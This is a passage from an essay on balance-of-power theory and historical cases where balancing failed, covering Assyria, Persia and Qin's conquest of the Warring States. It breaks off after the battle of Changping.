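# State systems in which balancing failed and one power absorbed the rest

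## What balance-of-power theory predicts and what would count as its failure

Balance-of-power theory holds that when one state in a group of independent states grows strong enough to threaten the rest, the others combine against it or build up their own strength, so that no single state comes to rule them all. The usual illustration is European history, in which the Habsburgs, Louis XIV and Napoleon each seemed for a time likely to become master of the continent, but none did. In ancient China and around the ancient Mediterranean, however, one state defeated its rivals and then governed their land itself. Why that happened, and how often, matters to anyone who counts on balancing to check a leading power, whether the United States after the Cold War or some future state far ahead in advanced AI.

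In 1953 the political scientist Ernst Haas found eight meanings of "balance of power" in use. *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) cites the United States' National Security Strategy of 2002, which promised "a balance of power that favors human freedom" and in effect meant American predominance. Most scholars mean nearly the opposite, a rough equality between two or more strong states, and balance-of-power theory is about this equality.

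### Why independent states should balance

A state system is a group of states that must each take the others' behaviour into account when making decisions. Scholars call such a system anarchic, meaning that it has no ruler, not that it is disorderly. With no government above them, states must each see to their own survival, and the greatest danger to a state's survival is another state, or a coalition, strong enough to subordinate it. States that put survival first will therefore watch for shifts in relative strength and try to offset them, as the political scientist Daniel Nexon explains in *Balancing and the balance of power, part 1*, a post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva. States that ignore such shifts lose ground until they hardly matter.

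Kenneth Waltz gave the argument its best-known modern form in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). In his account, states need not want a balance. Each looks after itself, and a balance results, much as a market price results from the dealings of people who never set out to fix one. Through the same process, "a balance, once disrupted, will be restored in one way or another." Waltz did not limit this claim to any place or period, and wrote that hegemony had led to balance "through all of the centuries we can contemplate".

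In Jack Levy's formulation of balance-of-power theory, hegemonies do not form in systems of many states because the other leading states see the threat of one coming and balance against it. Kaufman and colleagues set out to test this formulation, which comes from a chapter in Paul, Wirtz and Fortmann's *Balance of Power* (2004).

Not every realist (the school that explains world politics by the competition for power) accepts this. Nexon, again on Duck of Minerva, contrasts the idea of a "master law" with an older, more modest view. Until the end of the eighteenth century, most European writers treated balancing as advice to prudent rulers, and only a minority saw it as something like a law of nature. This difference matters a great deal for testing the theory, because rulers' failure to balance would not show that the advice was bad. Theorists of hegemonic stability and power transitions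 think that dominance by one state is normal and equality is the exception.

### What counts as balancing

Balancing is action meant to check a state that could dominate the system. States balance externally by forming alliances and internally by building up their own strength. For Waltz, internal balancing includes emulation, which means copying the leading state's weapons, institutions or methods to keep up with it. A threatened state can instead bandwagon, by siding with the strongest state for safety or a share of the gains, or pass the buck, by leaving others to resist that state.

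States responded to Napoleonic France in different ways. Austria, Russia and Britain formed a coalition in 1805, which was external balancing. Prussia stayed neutral while Austria and Russia lost at Austerlitz that year, a choice historians often read as buck-passing. After Napoleon crushed Prussia in 1806, Prussian reformers rebuilt the army partly on French lines, which was internal balancing by emulation. Bavaria fought on Napoleon's side and gained territory and a royal crown for its ruler.

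The Bavarian case also shows why the definition needs the words "the whole system". Bavaria allied with France and had good reason to fear Austria, the large neighbour that invaded it in 1805. Kaufman and colleagues' rule makes this bandwagoning, because an action is balancing only if it aims to check a potential ruler of the entire system. A state that joins the strongest power against a local rival is bandwagoning, whatever its reasons. Stephen Walt held instead that states balance against whichever state threatens them most, and on that view the alliance could be described as balancing against Austria. The stricter rule seems right, because almost every alliance is against somebody, and if any alliance counted as balancing, the theory could hardly fail. However, the rule makes the test depend on rulers' aims, for which the evidence from ancient kingdoms is often thin.

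### Process and outcome

Waltz and Levy each link a prediction about process, that states balance, to one about outcome, that no state dominates. One can hold without the other. Scholars usually describe the outcome by polarity, the number of great powers in a system: one (unipolar), two (bipolar), three (tripolar) or more (multipolar). Kaufman and colleagues treat a system with at least two great powers as balanced.

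| | No state dominates | One state dominates |
|---|---|---|
| **States balance** | Both predictions hold | Balancing came too late or was too weak |
| **States do not balance** | Something else stopped the leading state | Both predictions fail |

States can form a coalition in time, fight hard and still lose, in which case balance-of-power theory correctly predicts the process but not the outcome. A system can also stay balanced without any balancing, because a would-be conqueror goes bankrupt or falls into civil war before anyone has organised against it. *The Balance of Power in the Balance* (Nexon 2009) therefore separates theories of balancing from theories of power balances, and both from balance-of-power theory proper.

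One might rescue the theory by keeping its claim that states try to balance and dropping its prediction that a balance will result. Nexon considers this option in *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (Duck of Minerva, 2009) and concludes that only such a weak version could survive the evidence, though it would separate Waltz's mechanisms from his predictions. That would seriously weaken the theory, because nearly every conquest on record is compatible with the claim that threatened states tend to resist, and theorists who expect dominance also think that relative power matters under anarchy.

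The bottom left of the table poses a further difficulty. Levy argued that balancing often works by deterrence, with an ambitious state holding back because it foresees the coalition that would form against it. Historians may then find no coalition. Quiet periods are therefore weak evidence for or against the theory, and the informative cases are those in which one state did try to take control.

### Degrees of control

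Adam Watson, a historian of state systems, arranged degrees of dominance on a scale from fully independent states to a single empire. The great powers of eighteenth-century Europe stood near the independent end, since none took orders from another. Next comes hegemony, in which one state controls the foreign policy of others that remain formally independent. Poland during the Cold War had its own government and a seat at the United Nations, but Moscow set the limits of its foreign policy. Suzerainty, such as Ming China's over Korea and Vietnam, is further along the scale, as is dominion, in which the stronger state also has a say in how the weaker one governs itself. Assyria's control over Babylonia repeatedly shifted in degree.

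The most extreme outcome is absorption, in which the other states lose their independence and one state governs their territory directly. Rome absorbed Egypt in 30 BCE, when it ended the Ptolemaic dynasty and made the country a province. Enough absorption produces a universal empire, a single state that governs nearly all the territory and people of a state system. "Nearly" is needed because even Rome had independent neighbours, among them the German tribes and the Parthian Empire. Kaufman and colleagues class a system as mainly hierarchical once one state dominates most of it politically and militarily.

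On Levy's wording, the outcome prediction already fails under hegemony. A defender of Waltz could reply that Waltz said the balance would return but didn't say when. This reply has some force under hegemony, because the subordinate states still have rulers, treasuries and perhaps armies, and can break away when the leader weakens. After absorption, those states no longer exist to restore the balance. Revolt or invasion may break up the empire centuries later, but if the theory counted that as a restored balance, nothing could prove it wrong.

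### Two brakes on conquest

According to Hui's *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics*, a 2004 article on ancient China and early modern Europe, realists generally expect an opposing coalition and the rising cost of expansion to stop a conqueror. The rising cost would work even if no coalition formed.

Robert Gilpin argued in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981) that as a state extends its control, each further gain tends to cost more and yield less. The state takes the nearest and richest lands first, its supply lines lengthen, and it needs garrisons and officials to hold down people who do not want them there. Once the next conquest costs more than it brings in, expansion weakens the conqueror.

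Much of the difficulty of conquest comes from distance. A state's power declines away from home, at a rate the economist Kenneth Boulding called the loss-of-strength gradient. Suppose a state has a strength of 100 at home and loses 5 for every 100 kilometres. At a rival's capital 1,000 kilometres away it has a strength of only 50, so a rival with a strength of 60 is safe, though it is much weaker. If better roads and supply halve the loss, the attacker arrives with 75, and the rival is in danger even though its own strength hasn't changed.

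Gilpin drew the same lesson about transport, and did not think that rising costs had kept empires from forming. In farming societies land was the main source of wealth, so the larger state was usually the richer and stronger one, and conquest stayed profitable for a long time, though not indefinitely. Gilpin thought that in every known civilisation one state had at some time unified the system under its rule. Rising costs do limit expansion, but whether the other states survive depends on when conquest becomes unprofitable. They survive if that happens when the leading state holds a third of the system, but not if it happens only at the deserts and mountains beyond the last rival. The timing depends heavily on cumulation, the share of a conquered state's strength that the conqueror can add to its own. In the example above, a conqueror with a cumulation of one half would end the war with a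 strength of 130 instead of 100, leaving aside its losses, and the next rival would face that greater strength.

### Why the others may not combine

A balancing coalition is vulnerable to free riding because, if it stops a conqueror, every state in the system keeps its independence, including those that sent no soldiers. Economists call such a benefit a collective good, and Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that groups tend to supply too little of these goods because each member hopes the others will provide them.

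Suppose that five states face a conqueror with a 90 per cent chance of winning, and that each would lose 100 units if the conqueror won. Each state that goes to war loses 20 units in the fighting and lowers the conqueror's chances by 15 percentage points. A state that fights alone is worse off, because it loses 20 to reduce its expected loss by 15. If all five fight, the conqueror's chances drop to 15 per cent, and each state is better off by 55 (75 saved minus 20 lost in the fighting). But any one of them would be better off by 60 if it stayed out while the other four fought. All five can see this, so the coalition may never form.

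Balance-of-power theorists, John Mearsheimer in particular, answer that states differ in strength and location. A large state whose army lowers the conqueror's chances by 30 points has reason to fight whatever the others do, and a state on the conqueror's border can resist with less effort than a distant one that must first move its forces. So strong states and nearby ones should balance, distant states should pass the buck, and only very weak states should bandwagon. This answer is sensible, but it makes balancing depend on the states that the conqueror can reach first. If they fall one at a time, the distant states become the conqueror's neighbours and face a stronger enemy than the fallen states did.

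Horowitz (2001), in *The Balance of Power*, used game theory to show that if some coalition is always available to deter any threat, even states outside the smallest coalition able to win are safe from losing anything. Olson's argument casts doubt on whether such a coalition is always available.

Kaufman and colleagues list further obstacles to balancing. Rulers may not know until late which state is the main threat. Several states may be threats at once, so a coalition against the old leading power can clear the way for a new one. Quarrels between neighbours hinder balancing throughout. Internal balancing does not require allies, but the reforms that strengthen a state usually take something from people powerful enough to block them. A conqueror can also exploit these weaknesses by buying off coalition members one by one and by carrying out what Hui calls self-strengthening reforms of its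 own administration, taxation and conscription.

### Why Europe cannot settle the question

Balance-of-power theory and most of the evidence for it come from modern Europe. Kaufman and colleagues point out that European cases can count against the theory or support it as an account of Europe, but they cannot show that it holds anywhere else, because theorists built it to fit them. Testing whether it holds more generally requires cases from other state systems.

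Europe had features that may have helped preserve its balance of power. The historian Ludwig Dehio argued that powers from the edge of the system, Russia and later the United States, repeatedly intervened to save the balance when the states at the centre could not. Members of the English School, who stress the shared ideas of a society of states, add that European rulers thought it right to preserve the balance. A system closed to outsiders, or one whose rulers considered a single empire the proper order, might behave differently.

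Levy and Thompson (2010) argue in *Balancing on Land and at Sea* that the theory's core claims apply to Europe and perhaps to some other self-contained continental systems, but not to the global system of sea powers. Waltz could not accept that limit because he had claimed that the theory held in all centuries. He even cited the Warring States of ancient China as an example of the same kind of politics, though that system ended in 221 BCE with one state in control of all the others. To test the broader claim, Kaufman and colleagues assembled studies of the ancient Near East, China, India, Greece and Persia, Rome, the Americas before and after Columbus, and early modern East Asia, along with a count of how often systems were balanced over most of recorded history. Theorists had used hardly any of this evidence to develop the theory.

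## Assyria and Persia in the ancient Near East, c. 900–525 BCE

In 900 BCE Assyria was a middle-sized kingdom on the upper Tigris, in what is now northern Iraq. Its neighbours were Babylonia to the south, Elam in south-western Iran, Urartu in the mountains around Lake Van, and dozens of small kingdoms between the Euphrates and the Mediterranean, with Egypt beyond them. By 670 Assyria governed or dominated all of these except Urartu and Elam. Babylon and the Medes, a people of western Iran, destroyed Assyria between 614 and 609. For about sixty years the region again had several great powers, and then Persia conquered them all. The period has many examples of both balancing and balancing failure. Stuart Kaufman and William Wohlforth cover the years 900 to 600 in *Balancing and Balancing Failure in Biblical Times*, a chapter in the volume that Kaufman and colleagues edited.

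### The coalition at Qarqar

King Shalmaneser III of Assyria (859–824 BCE) reached the Mediterranean in 857 and settled Assyrians in northern Syria the next year. These moves drove the remaining western kingdoms into a defensive alliance, according to *Qarqar (853 BCE)*, an article on the ancient history website Livius. In the spring of 853 Shalmaneser crossed the Euphrates to force a battle.

Five kingdoms of northern Syria and southern Anatolia, among them Carchemish and Arpad, sent envoys to assure Shalmaneser III of their loyalty, as did two kingdoms he had recently conquered. The people of Aleppo "were afraid of battle" and paid him silver and gold, according to his inscription (Posen Library, *Shalmaneser III, Kurkh Monolith*). These kingdoms were close to Assyria, which should have inclined them to resist, but they were weak and gave way. The resistance came from further south, where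 Hamath, Damascus and Israel had larger armies.

Shalmaneser listed his opponents on a stone slab, the Kurkh Stela. Hadadezer of Damascus brought 1,200 chariots, 1,200 cavalry and 20,000 infantry. Irhuleni of Hamath had about half as many of each, and Ahab of Israel had 10,000 infantry and 2,000 chariots, so many that some historians suspect a scribe's mistake. Several Phoenician ports sent a few hundred men each, and an Arabian ruler came with 1,000 camels. The Jewish Virtual Library's *Shalmaneser III* includes Egyptian troops in the coalition. These were probably the 1,000 men whom Livius assigns to the Phoenician port of Sumur. If so, Egypt sent a twentieth as many infantry as Damascus, which looks more like buck-passing than balancing.

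Shalmaneser claimed to have killed 14,000 men and blocked the Orontes river with their corpses. But he took neither Hamath nor Damascus, as Bible Gateway's *Shalmaneser* notes, and had to fight the coalition again in 849, 848 and 845. The French Ministry of Culture's *Qarqar (battle of)* calls the battle "at best, indecisive". Livius calls it a strategic victory for the coalition because Carchemish and Arpad had turned against Assyria by 849. The coalition was external balancing much as the theory describes it, and it held Assyria back for about a decade.

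The alliance then broke up from within. Hazael, a usurper, took the throne of Damascus around 842, and the biblical books of Kings describe a war between Israel and Damascus soon afterwards. When Shalmaneser came back in 841, Hazael fought him alone. The Assyrians plundered the country around Damascus and collected tribute from Tyre, Sidon and Jehu, the new king of Israel. *Shalmaneser III in the West* (2002) stresses the advantages for Jehu of leaving the coalition. One clear advantage was that the Assyrians were now attacking Israel's enemy, while Israel only had to pay tribute. But the Assyrians stopped marching on Damascus after a few more years, and Hazael then seized Israel's land east of the Jordan.

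### How far to trust the victors

Much of this story comes from the inscriptions of Assyrian kings, who wrote to impress gods, subjects and successors, so the inscriptions are poor evidence for who won. Shalmaneser's count of the enemy dead at Qarqar rose from 14,000 to 25,000 in annals written about ten years later. The inscriptions are more reliable for routes, dates and lists of enemies, because the Assyrians named each year after an official and kept separate lists of the years, which historians can compare with the annals. Repeated campaigns against the same enemy also show that a king's earlier victories had settled little.

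Babylonian records sometimes provide a second account. Sargon II of Assyria claimed to have defeated the Elamites at Der in 720. According to the Babylonian Chronicle, a year-by-year record, the Elamites defeated Sargon, and their Babylonian allies arrived too late to fight. The king of Babylon claimed the victory anyway in his own inscription. The Chronicle is the most believable of the three, since its compilers had no obvious reason to invent their own side's late arrival.

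Missing records are harder to correct for, and they probably make balancing look rarer than it was. The political scientist Wilkinson notes in *The Power Configuration Sequence of the Central World System, 1500–700 BC* that the most detailed sources for these centuries tend to come from "boastful victors". Elam and the small Syrian kingdoms left very little about their diplomacy, and an Assyrian king deterred from marching by an alliance would have had no reason to record it in an inscription.

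### How conquest made Assyria stronger

In the early eighth century Assyria was weak. Its provincial governors behaved almost like independent rulers, and Urartu drew several north Syrian kingdoms to its side. Tiglath-Pileser III, who took the Assyrian throne in 745, ended both problems. In 743 he defeated Urartu and four allied kingdoms, and after a long siege he turned one of them, Arpad, into a province. Earlier kings had also annexed land, but west of the Euphrates they had mostly taken tribute instead. Tiglath-Pileser and his successors made annexation the usual punishment for rebellion.

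A king who paid tribute to Assyria normally kept his throne. If he rebelled, the Assyrians often replaced him with a more obedient relative and took part of his land. After a further rebellion, they abolished the kingship and sent a governor, turning the vassal kingdom into a province. The governor brought a garrison and scribes, who assessed the fields. Farmers owed him a share of their grain and straw, as well as labour and military service. He stored grain for the royal army, so the next campaign could draw supplies from the new province instead of the distant Tigris. Relays of riders on fresh mules took his reports to the king. With local supplies and fast reports, Assyria lost less of its strength with distance.

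Deportation made the new provinces safer to hold. The Assyrians removed the people most able to organise a revolt, such as officials, soldiers and craftsmen, along with their families, and often settled captives from another region in their place. These newcomers had no local allies and depended on the governor for land and protection. The deportees farmed thinly settled districts elsewhere or helped build Assyria's capitals. W. W. Norton's *The Revival of the Assyrian Empire*, a textbook chapter, states that Sargon II deported most of the people of Israel after its fall in 722. Sargon himself claimed to have taken 27,290 people from Samaria, Israel's capital. Archaeologists estimate that the kingdom had well over 100,000 people, so he probably removed the leading families and left most villagers in place.

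Assyria put soldiers from conquered states into its standing army, which served all year and was joined by men the king called up for campaigns. Israel's charioteers had fought Assyria at Qarqar. Sargon later took the crews of 50 chariots from Samaria, its capital, and Assyrian military lists name Samarian officers in his service. When he annexed Carchemish in 717, he took 50 chariots, 200 cavalry and 3,000 infantry.

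Babylonia added much less to Assyria's strength than Syria did. Assyrian kings tried ruling Babylon in person, through a client and through a son, and in 689 Sennacherib sacked the city. The Babylonians kept rebelling, and putting them down took a great deal of Assyria's resources. In Egypt, which King Esarhaddon invaded in 671, the Assyrians relied mainly on local princes. One of these, Psamtik I, reunited the country and stopped paying tribute within about twenty years. Assyria thus gained much of the strength of the lands near home, where governors ruled directly, but little from the large, old kingdoms that might have added most.

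### Who resisted and who did not

| Period | Resisted Assyria | Submitted or helped Assyria | Fought a neighbour or stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| **853–841** | Damascus, Hamath, Israel and smaller allies | Aleppo and much of northern Syria; Israel from 841 | Israel and Damascus fought each other |
| **743–732** | Urartu with four allies; later Damascus and Israel | Judah | Damascus and Israel attacked Judah |
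| **721–689** | Babylon and Elam; Hamath; Urartu until 714; Judah and Egypt in 701 | Most other Levantine kings | Urartu after 714 |
| **671–646** | Egypt, then Babylon and Elam | Levantine kings, who sent troops against Egypt | Urartu; rival Elamite princes |

States balanced a good deal, but mostly at different times. Judah shows how a local quarrel could open the way for Assyria. Around 734 Damascus and Israel attacked Judah, probably to force it into an alliance against Assyria. King Ahaz of Judah sent silver and gold to Tiglath-Pileser and asked for help. Ahaz had good reason to fear his neighbours, but he was bandwagoning, as Bavaria did when it allied with Napoleon. Tiglath-Pileser annexed Damascus and much of Israel. Judah survived as a vassal. The Norton chapter calls it loyal and quiet, but its next king, Hezekiah, rebelled and lost most of his towns to Sennacherib in 701.

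Elam and Babylon were the most persistent balancers. Elam wanted an independent Babylonia between itself and Assyria, and in 691 the Babylonians emptied a temple treasury to pay for Elamite help. The Babylonians also sought allies further away, sending an embassy to Hezekiah in Jerusalem. But no source describes a joint campaign by Elam, Urartu and Egypt, which lay on different sides of Assyria. Assyrian kings could usually finish one war before starting another. When Babylon rose again in 652 with help from Elam and the Arabs, the records show no action by Urartu or Egypt. The Assyrians retook Babylon in 648 and sacked Susa, an Elamite capital, soon afterwards.

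Urartu came closest to emulating Assyria. Its kings had adopted Assyrian writing and royal titles in the ninth century, and they built fortresses and appointed governors. But their mountain kingdom had far less farmland than Assyria, and in the 710s they had to fight the Cimmerians, raiders from the north. The archaeologist Düring (2023) writes in *The Remarkable Rise of Assyria* that no other Iron Age state matched Assyria in size. This supports a warning from Kaufman and colleagues that coalitions of small states tend to break apart over time when they face an empire larger than any member.

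### The coalition that destroyed Assyria

Ashurbanipal, the last strong king of Assyria, died around 631, and rivals fought over the succession. Nabopolassar became king of Babylon in 626 and spent about ten years driving out Assyrian troops before he invaded Assyria. The Medes attacked separately and took the old capital, Ashur, in 614. According to the Babylonian Chronicle, Nabopolassar arrived after the battle and made an alliance with the Median king, Cyaxares, beside the captured city. Together they took Nineveh in 612. The last Assyrian king held out at Harran, in the west, until 610 and failed to retake the city in 609.

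This sequence fits two of the propositions that Kaufman and colleagues derive from balance-of-power theory: that states will balance against a dominant power as it loses the ability to enforce its position, and that an expanding empire draws in new opponents from beyond the old system, as Assyria did with the Medes. It does not support the claim that balancing stops hegemonies from forming, because Assyria had already dominated the region for about a century when its enemies combined, and they did so only once it was losing.

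Egypt sent an army to help Assyria as early as 616, less than fifty years after the Assyrians had sacked Thebes. Its rulers left no explanation, but a weak Assyria was no danger to them and might have kept Babylon and the Medes out of Syria. They also wanted Syria for themselves. Pharaoh Necho II occupied it as Assyria collapsed but lost it to Nebuchadnezzar of Babylon after the battle of Carchemish in 605. Egypt was balancing only if its rulers also feared that one of the victors would dominate the region, and they may well have.

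### Persia takes the four successors

Babylon, Egypt, Media and Lydia, a rich kingdom in western Anatolia, were now the leading powers, and for a while none could dominate the others. Some historians doubt that the Medes had a centralised empire, but their neighbours clearly treated them as a major power. Lydia and Media fought for five years, until an eclipse, probably the one in 585 BCE, interrupted a battle. According to the Greek historian Herodotus, representatives of Babylon and Cilicia then helped arrange a peace, which the two royal houses sealed with a marriage.

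Cyrus, king of Persia, upset this arrangement from within Media's sphere. The Median king Astyages marched against him in 550, but the Median army mutinied and handed Astyages over. Nabonidus of Babylon still saw Media as the danger when Persia took its place. He welcomed the Medes' defeat because they had stood in the way of his plan to rebuild a temple at Harran, and in an inscription he credited the god Marduk with sending Cyrus against them.

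If Herodotus is right, Croesus of Lydia saw the danger from Cyrus and made alliances with Egypt, Babylon and Sparta. He crossed into Cyrus's territory and fought a drawn battle at Pteria in central Anatolia. He then went home to Sardis, dismissed his mercenaries and asked his allies to join him there in the fifth month from then. Cyrus followed at once, defeated the Lydians outside the city and took it after a fourteen-day siege. The Spartans had their ships ready when they heard that Sardis had fallen.

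Herodotus wrote about a century later, and his story of Croesus is full of oracles and moral lessons. The alliance with Sparta is plausible, because Greeks could have preserved a memory of it, and Herodotus mentions gifts between the two sides. The alliance with Babylon is much less certain. No known Babylonian text mentions it, and the Babylonian Chronicle places Nabonidus at an oasis in Arabia in 547, with his army at home in Babylonia. The Chronicle also records a campaign by Cyrus that year, but the tablet is damaged and scholars dispute the name of the country he attacked, so the usual date for Lydia's fall, 547 or 546, is open to question.

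Even if all three alliances existed, no allied troops reached the Lydians in time. Croesus had planned for a spring campaign, and his allies were weeks or months away. Sparta could reach him only by sea, and Babylon and Egypt faced long marches. Cyrus only had to move faster than the allies could gather, and Croesus made this easier by mistakenly sending his hired troops home.

Babylon and Egypt then had several years to prepare, but there is no record of a joint defence. Cyrus defeated the Babylonian army at Opis in 539, and his troops entered Babylon without a fight. His son Cambyses invaded Egypt in 525. Arabs supplied water for the desert crossing, and Polycrates of Samos, once Egypt's ally, offered ships. The Phoenician cities, which had passed to Persia after the fall of Babylon, provided the core of the fleet. In about 25 years Persia had absorbed all four powers.

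### Does Assyria's fall rescue the theory?

For most of the 380 years from 710, when Sargon retook Babylon, to 330, when Alexander completed his defeat of Persia, one empire was much stronger than any rival. The balance did return, as Waltz predicted, but only for about sixty years. The dominance had limits, since Wilkinson finds no universal empire in the region before 700, where his study stops, and Egypt broke away from Persia for about sixty years after 404. Still, a theory that treats balance as the normal condition has to explain why it was the exception here for almost four centuries.

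The coalition of 614 also left Assyria's methods of rule in place. Iravani Ghadim and Amiri Nejad, who study Assyrian hegemony, conclude that Assyria's regional order outlasted it and shaped the empires that followed. Babylon deported people from Judah much as Assyria had from Israel, and Persia governed through provinces. Cyrus faced fewer independent states than Shalmaneser had, and many of the people he conquered already paid taxes to a distant king. Damascus, Hamath and Israel had supplied most of the army at Qarqar, but when Croesus sought allies, all three had been without kings for more than 170 years.

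## Qin and the Warring States of China, 356–221 BCE

In 356 BCE Qin was one of seven large kingdoms in what is now northern and central China, and by no means the strongest. It lay in the west, around modern Xi'an. Han, Wei and Zhao held the centre, Chu the south, Yan the north-east and Qi the eastern coast. By 221 Qin had conquered the other six, and its king called himself the First Emperor. Hui thinks that Waltz, who cited these kingdoms to support his theory, was right about the first three centuries of their history but ignored how it ended.

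### Three centuries in which balancing worked

The Zhou kings had governed much of this region through relatives and allies, to whom they granted land. After an attack by tribal enemies in 771 BCE, they lost control of these lords, who still honoured the king in their rituals but fought and made alliances as they pleased. Hui dates the state system from 656, the year of the first war to involve most of the major powers. Chu had been attacking Zheng, a smaller state in the central plain, and Qi raised a northern alliance to stop Chu.

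Power struggles at home soon weakened Qi, but Jin took its place and checked Chu again in 632. The two camps fought for most of a century without either subduing the other, and made peace in 546. Wu, Chu's south-eastern neighbour, captured the Chu capital in 506. Qin helped drive Wu out, and Yue, a neighbour of Wu, conquered Wu in 473. By 453 three noble families had divided Jin into Han, Wei and Zhao. Wei was at first the strongest state of the new period, but when it invaded Zhao in 354 and Han in 344, Qi intervened and defeated it both times. Qi was then the leading state until a coalition ruined it in 284.

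Balancing explains much of this record but not all of it. Wu had expanded too far, and Jin broke up from within. The large states also absorbed small ones while they checked each other. Qi Haixia's *Balancing in Ancient China* describes a fall from hundreds of states to seven large ones and a few medium-sized ones. The aims of war also changed. In the earlier centuries, a victorious state usually wanted the others to accept it as their leader and as protector of the Zhou king. Chu, for example, defeated the small state of Chen and then let it recover. In the Warring States period, from 453 to 221 BCE, rulers fought to annex land.

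### Qin's reforms

For most of the period from 656 to 357 BCE, Qin posed little threat to other states. By Hui's count, it started 11 of the 161 wars that involved a great power in those years, or 7 per cent. Between 419 and 385 it lost its land on the west bank of the Yellow River to Wei. In 356 its ruler began a series of reforms under Shang Yang, a minister who came from another state.

Qin removed the hereditary nobles from its administration and appointed officials on merit. It divided the country into prefectures, counties, townships and villages, so that the court's orders reached individual households. It granted land to every registered man, which encouraged farming, and taxed away almost everything a family produced beyond its own needs. Hui cites an estimate that the tax took nearly two thirds of a household's output, but adds that nobody has studied the whole burden systematically.

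The same households supplied the army. All men owed military service, and Qin also kept an elite professional force. Soldiers who won battles received land, honours and servants, while those who deserted, surrendered or lost faced torture or death. *Serving All-under-Heaven* (Pines 2025) describes how a scale of ranks open to brave soldiers and hard-working farmers replaced the old aristocratic titles. The most reliable way for a soldier to rise through these ranks was to cut off enemy heads.

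Other states, Wei in particular, had already tried most of these measures. Qin copied them, applied them more thoroughly and made them permanent. It had what economic historians call the advantage of backwardness, because a state that reforms late can pick from methods that others have tested.

In *How Tilly's State Formation Paradigm is Revolutionizing the Study of Chinese State-making*, Hui traces her term "self-strengthening reforms" to a nineteenth-century Chinese reform movement and the ancient slogan "rich country and strong army". She presents the land grants as part of a bargain, in which rulers who needed willing soldiers gave peasants land in return for military service, taxes and labour. The word "bargain" understates the coercion in a system that killed deserters, but the exchange helps to explain how Qin could raise huge armies from its own people without hiring mercenaries or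 depending on allies.

### How a conqueror can beat the two brakes

Hui argues that an ambitious ruler can weaken the two checks on conquest, opposing coalitions and rising costs, through self-strengthening reforms, diplomacy that divides the opposition, and ruthless stratagems such as deception, bribery and the mass killing of prisoners. Hui criticizes realists for treating these checks as nearly automatic.

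Divisive diplomacy prevents or breaks up coalitions. Deception lets a ruler take land while losing few soldiers. Hui gives most weight to reform, because it works against both brakes on expansion. Good administrators can feed an army far from home, so the state loses less strength with distance. They can also tax and conscript a conquered population, so conquests add more to the state's strength. And a state that fights with its own soldiers need not share the spoils with allies or worry that they will change sides.

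Each conquest can make the next one easier. Suppose Qin has a strength of 100 and a rival has 80. Qin takes a quarter of the rival's land and can use half of its value. Qin now has 110 and the rival 60, so Qin's lead has grown from 25 per cent to 83 per cent. Killing captured soldiers adds nothing to the victor's strength, but it widens the gap by keeping the loser from recovering.

In Hui's theory, whether a conqueror wins depends on how well each side competes. She uses the same theory to explain why no conqueror succeeded in early modern Europe. It is difficult to refute because either result is compatible with it. The useful test is whether Qin used these methods and whether they made a difference when it pulled ahead.

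### Hezong and lianheng

In the 330s and 320s, diplomats in the other states began to promote *hezong*, a policy of uniting the weaker states to resist Qin. The term means roughly "joining vertically" and refers to the north-south line that Qin's rivals formed. Qin answered with *lianheng*, "linking horizontally", which meant making separate deals with states to the east so that they would not unite. In balance-of-power theory, *hezong* was external balancing, and *lianheng* was an invitation to bandwagon with Qin.

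*Lianheng* worked far better. By Hui's count, Qin started 51 of the 95 great-power wars fought between 356 and 221 and won 47 of them. Only eight alliances formed in response to its attacks. Three of them defeated Qin, and Qin defeated or dissolved the other five. Meanwhile, the six rivals attacked each other in 27 of the 95 wars. Hui thinks this figure is too low because she counts only wars involving at least one great power, and several of the six lost that rank long before the end of the period.

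The rise in Qin's share of wars, from 7 per cent to 54, probably exaggerates how much its behaviour changed. Much of what historians know about the early wars comes from the *Zuozhuan*, a history that mentions Qin only in passing, as Pines (2005) points out in *Biases and Their Sources*. For the later wars they rely on the *Shiji*, a history by Sima Qian (c. 145–90 BCE), whose chapters on Qin draw on Qin's own lost records. Early wars that Qin started are therefore easier to miss than late ones, and its record of victories may look better than it was. The 27 wars among the rivals do not raise this doubt, because Qin's scribes had less reason to record them than their own side's campaigns.

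The diplomat Zhang Yi reportedly told the king of Qin that *hezong* was impractical because "even blood brothers fight over money". Each state that lost land to Qin had an incentive to make up the loss by taking from a weaker state. Qi Haixia gives the example of Yan, which attacked Zhao in 251 soon after Zhao had survived a long war with Qin. A ruler in Yan could see Zhao's weakness as an opportunity, even though Zhao was the main obstacle between Yan and Qin.

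### From the false land offer to the ruin of Qi

Qin made its first large gain against Wei. After Qi crushed Wei in 341, Qin invaded from the west. Its commander, Shang Yang, was not sure he could win a battle, so he invited Wei's commander to peace talks, seized him, and took territory with little fighting. Hui dates the reversal in strength between Qin and Wei to this episode.

In 312 Qin faced an alliance between Qi and Chu, the two strongest states of the time. Qin offered the king of Chu 600 *li* of land to abandon Qi, but handed over only 6 *li* after he did so. The furious king launched two badly planned attacks on Qin while Qi looked on. He lost both, along with 600 *li* and two cities. A *li* was about half a kilometre, but historians disagree on whether the story means 600 square *li* (some 144 square kilometres) or a square with sides of 600 *li*. The latter would be larger than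 Austria, and an offer of that size should have made the king suspicious.

Qin could still lose. Qi, Han and Wei joined forces against it in 298 and won. But in 293 Qin destroyed the best troops of Han and Wei, and neither was a great power afterwards. By 288 Qin had caught up with Qi, and contemporaries ranked the two together as lords of the west and the east. Qi brought another coalition against Qin the next year.

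Qi then began to alarm its neighbours more than Qin did. In 286 it annexed Song, a wealthy, medium-sized kingdom, and they feared that they would be next. Yan also wanted revenge for Qi's interference during a civil war some thirty years earlier. In 284 Yan, Zhao, Han and Wei attacked Qi, and Qin joined them. The coalition nearly destroyed Qi, which regained its independence in 279 but never its former strength.

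The war of 284 BCE was balancing in the strict sense and it succeeded, but it was a disaster for most of the participants because it ruined the only state that could match Qin.

### Changping and after

Once Qi was no longer an obstacle, Qin turned on Chu. Before attacking in 279, it asked Zhao for peace so that no enemy would strike it from behind, and Zhao agreed. Qin took the western half of Chu. Zhao was now Qin's strongest remaining rival. It had reformed its army and created an independent cavalry in 307, but had used these forces to conquer the kingdom of Zhongshan and expand in the north.

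Qin and Zhao fought after 262 over Shangdang, a district of Han. The ruler of Han decided to surrender it to Qin, but the district's people refused and offered it to Zhao, as Pines recounts. Zhao's army held out against Qin for two years. Unable to win by force, Qin bribed high officials at the Zhao court to have the commander dismissed. In 260 his successor suffered a crushing defeat at Changping.

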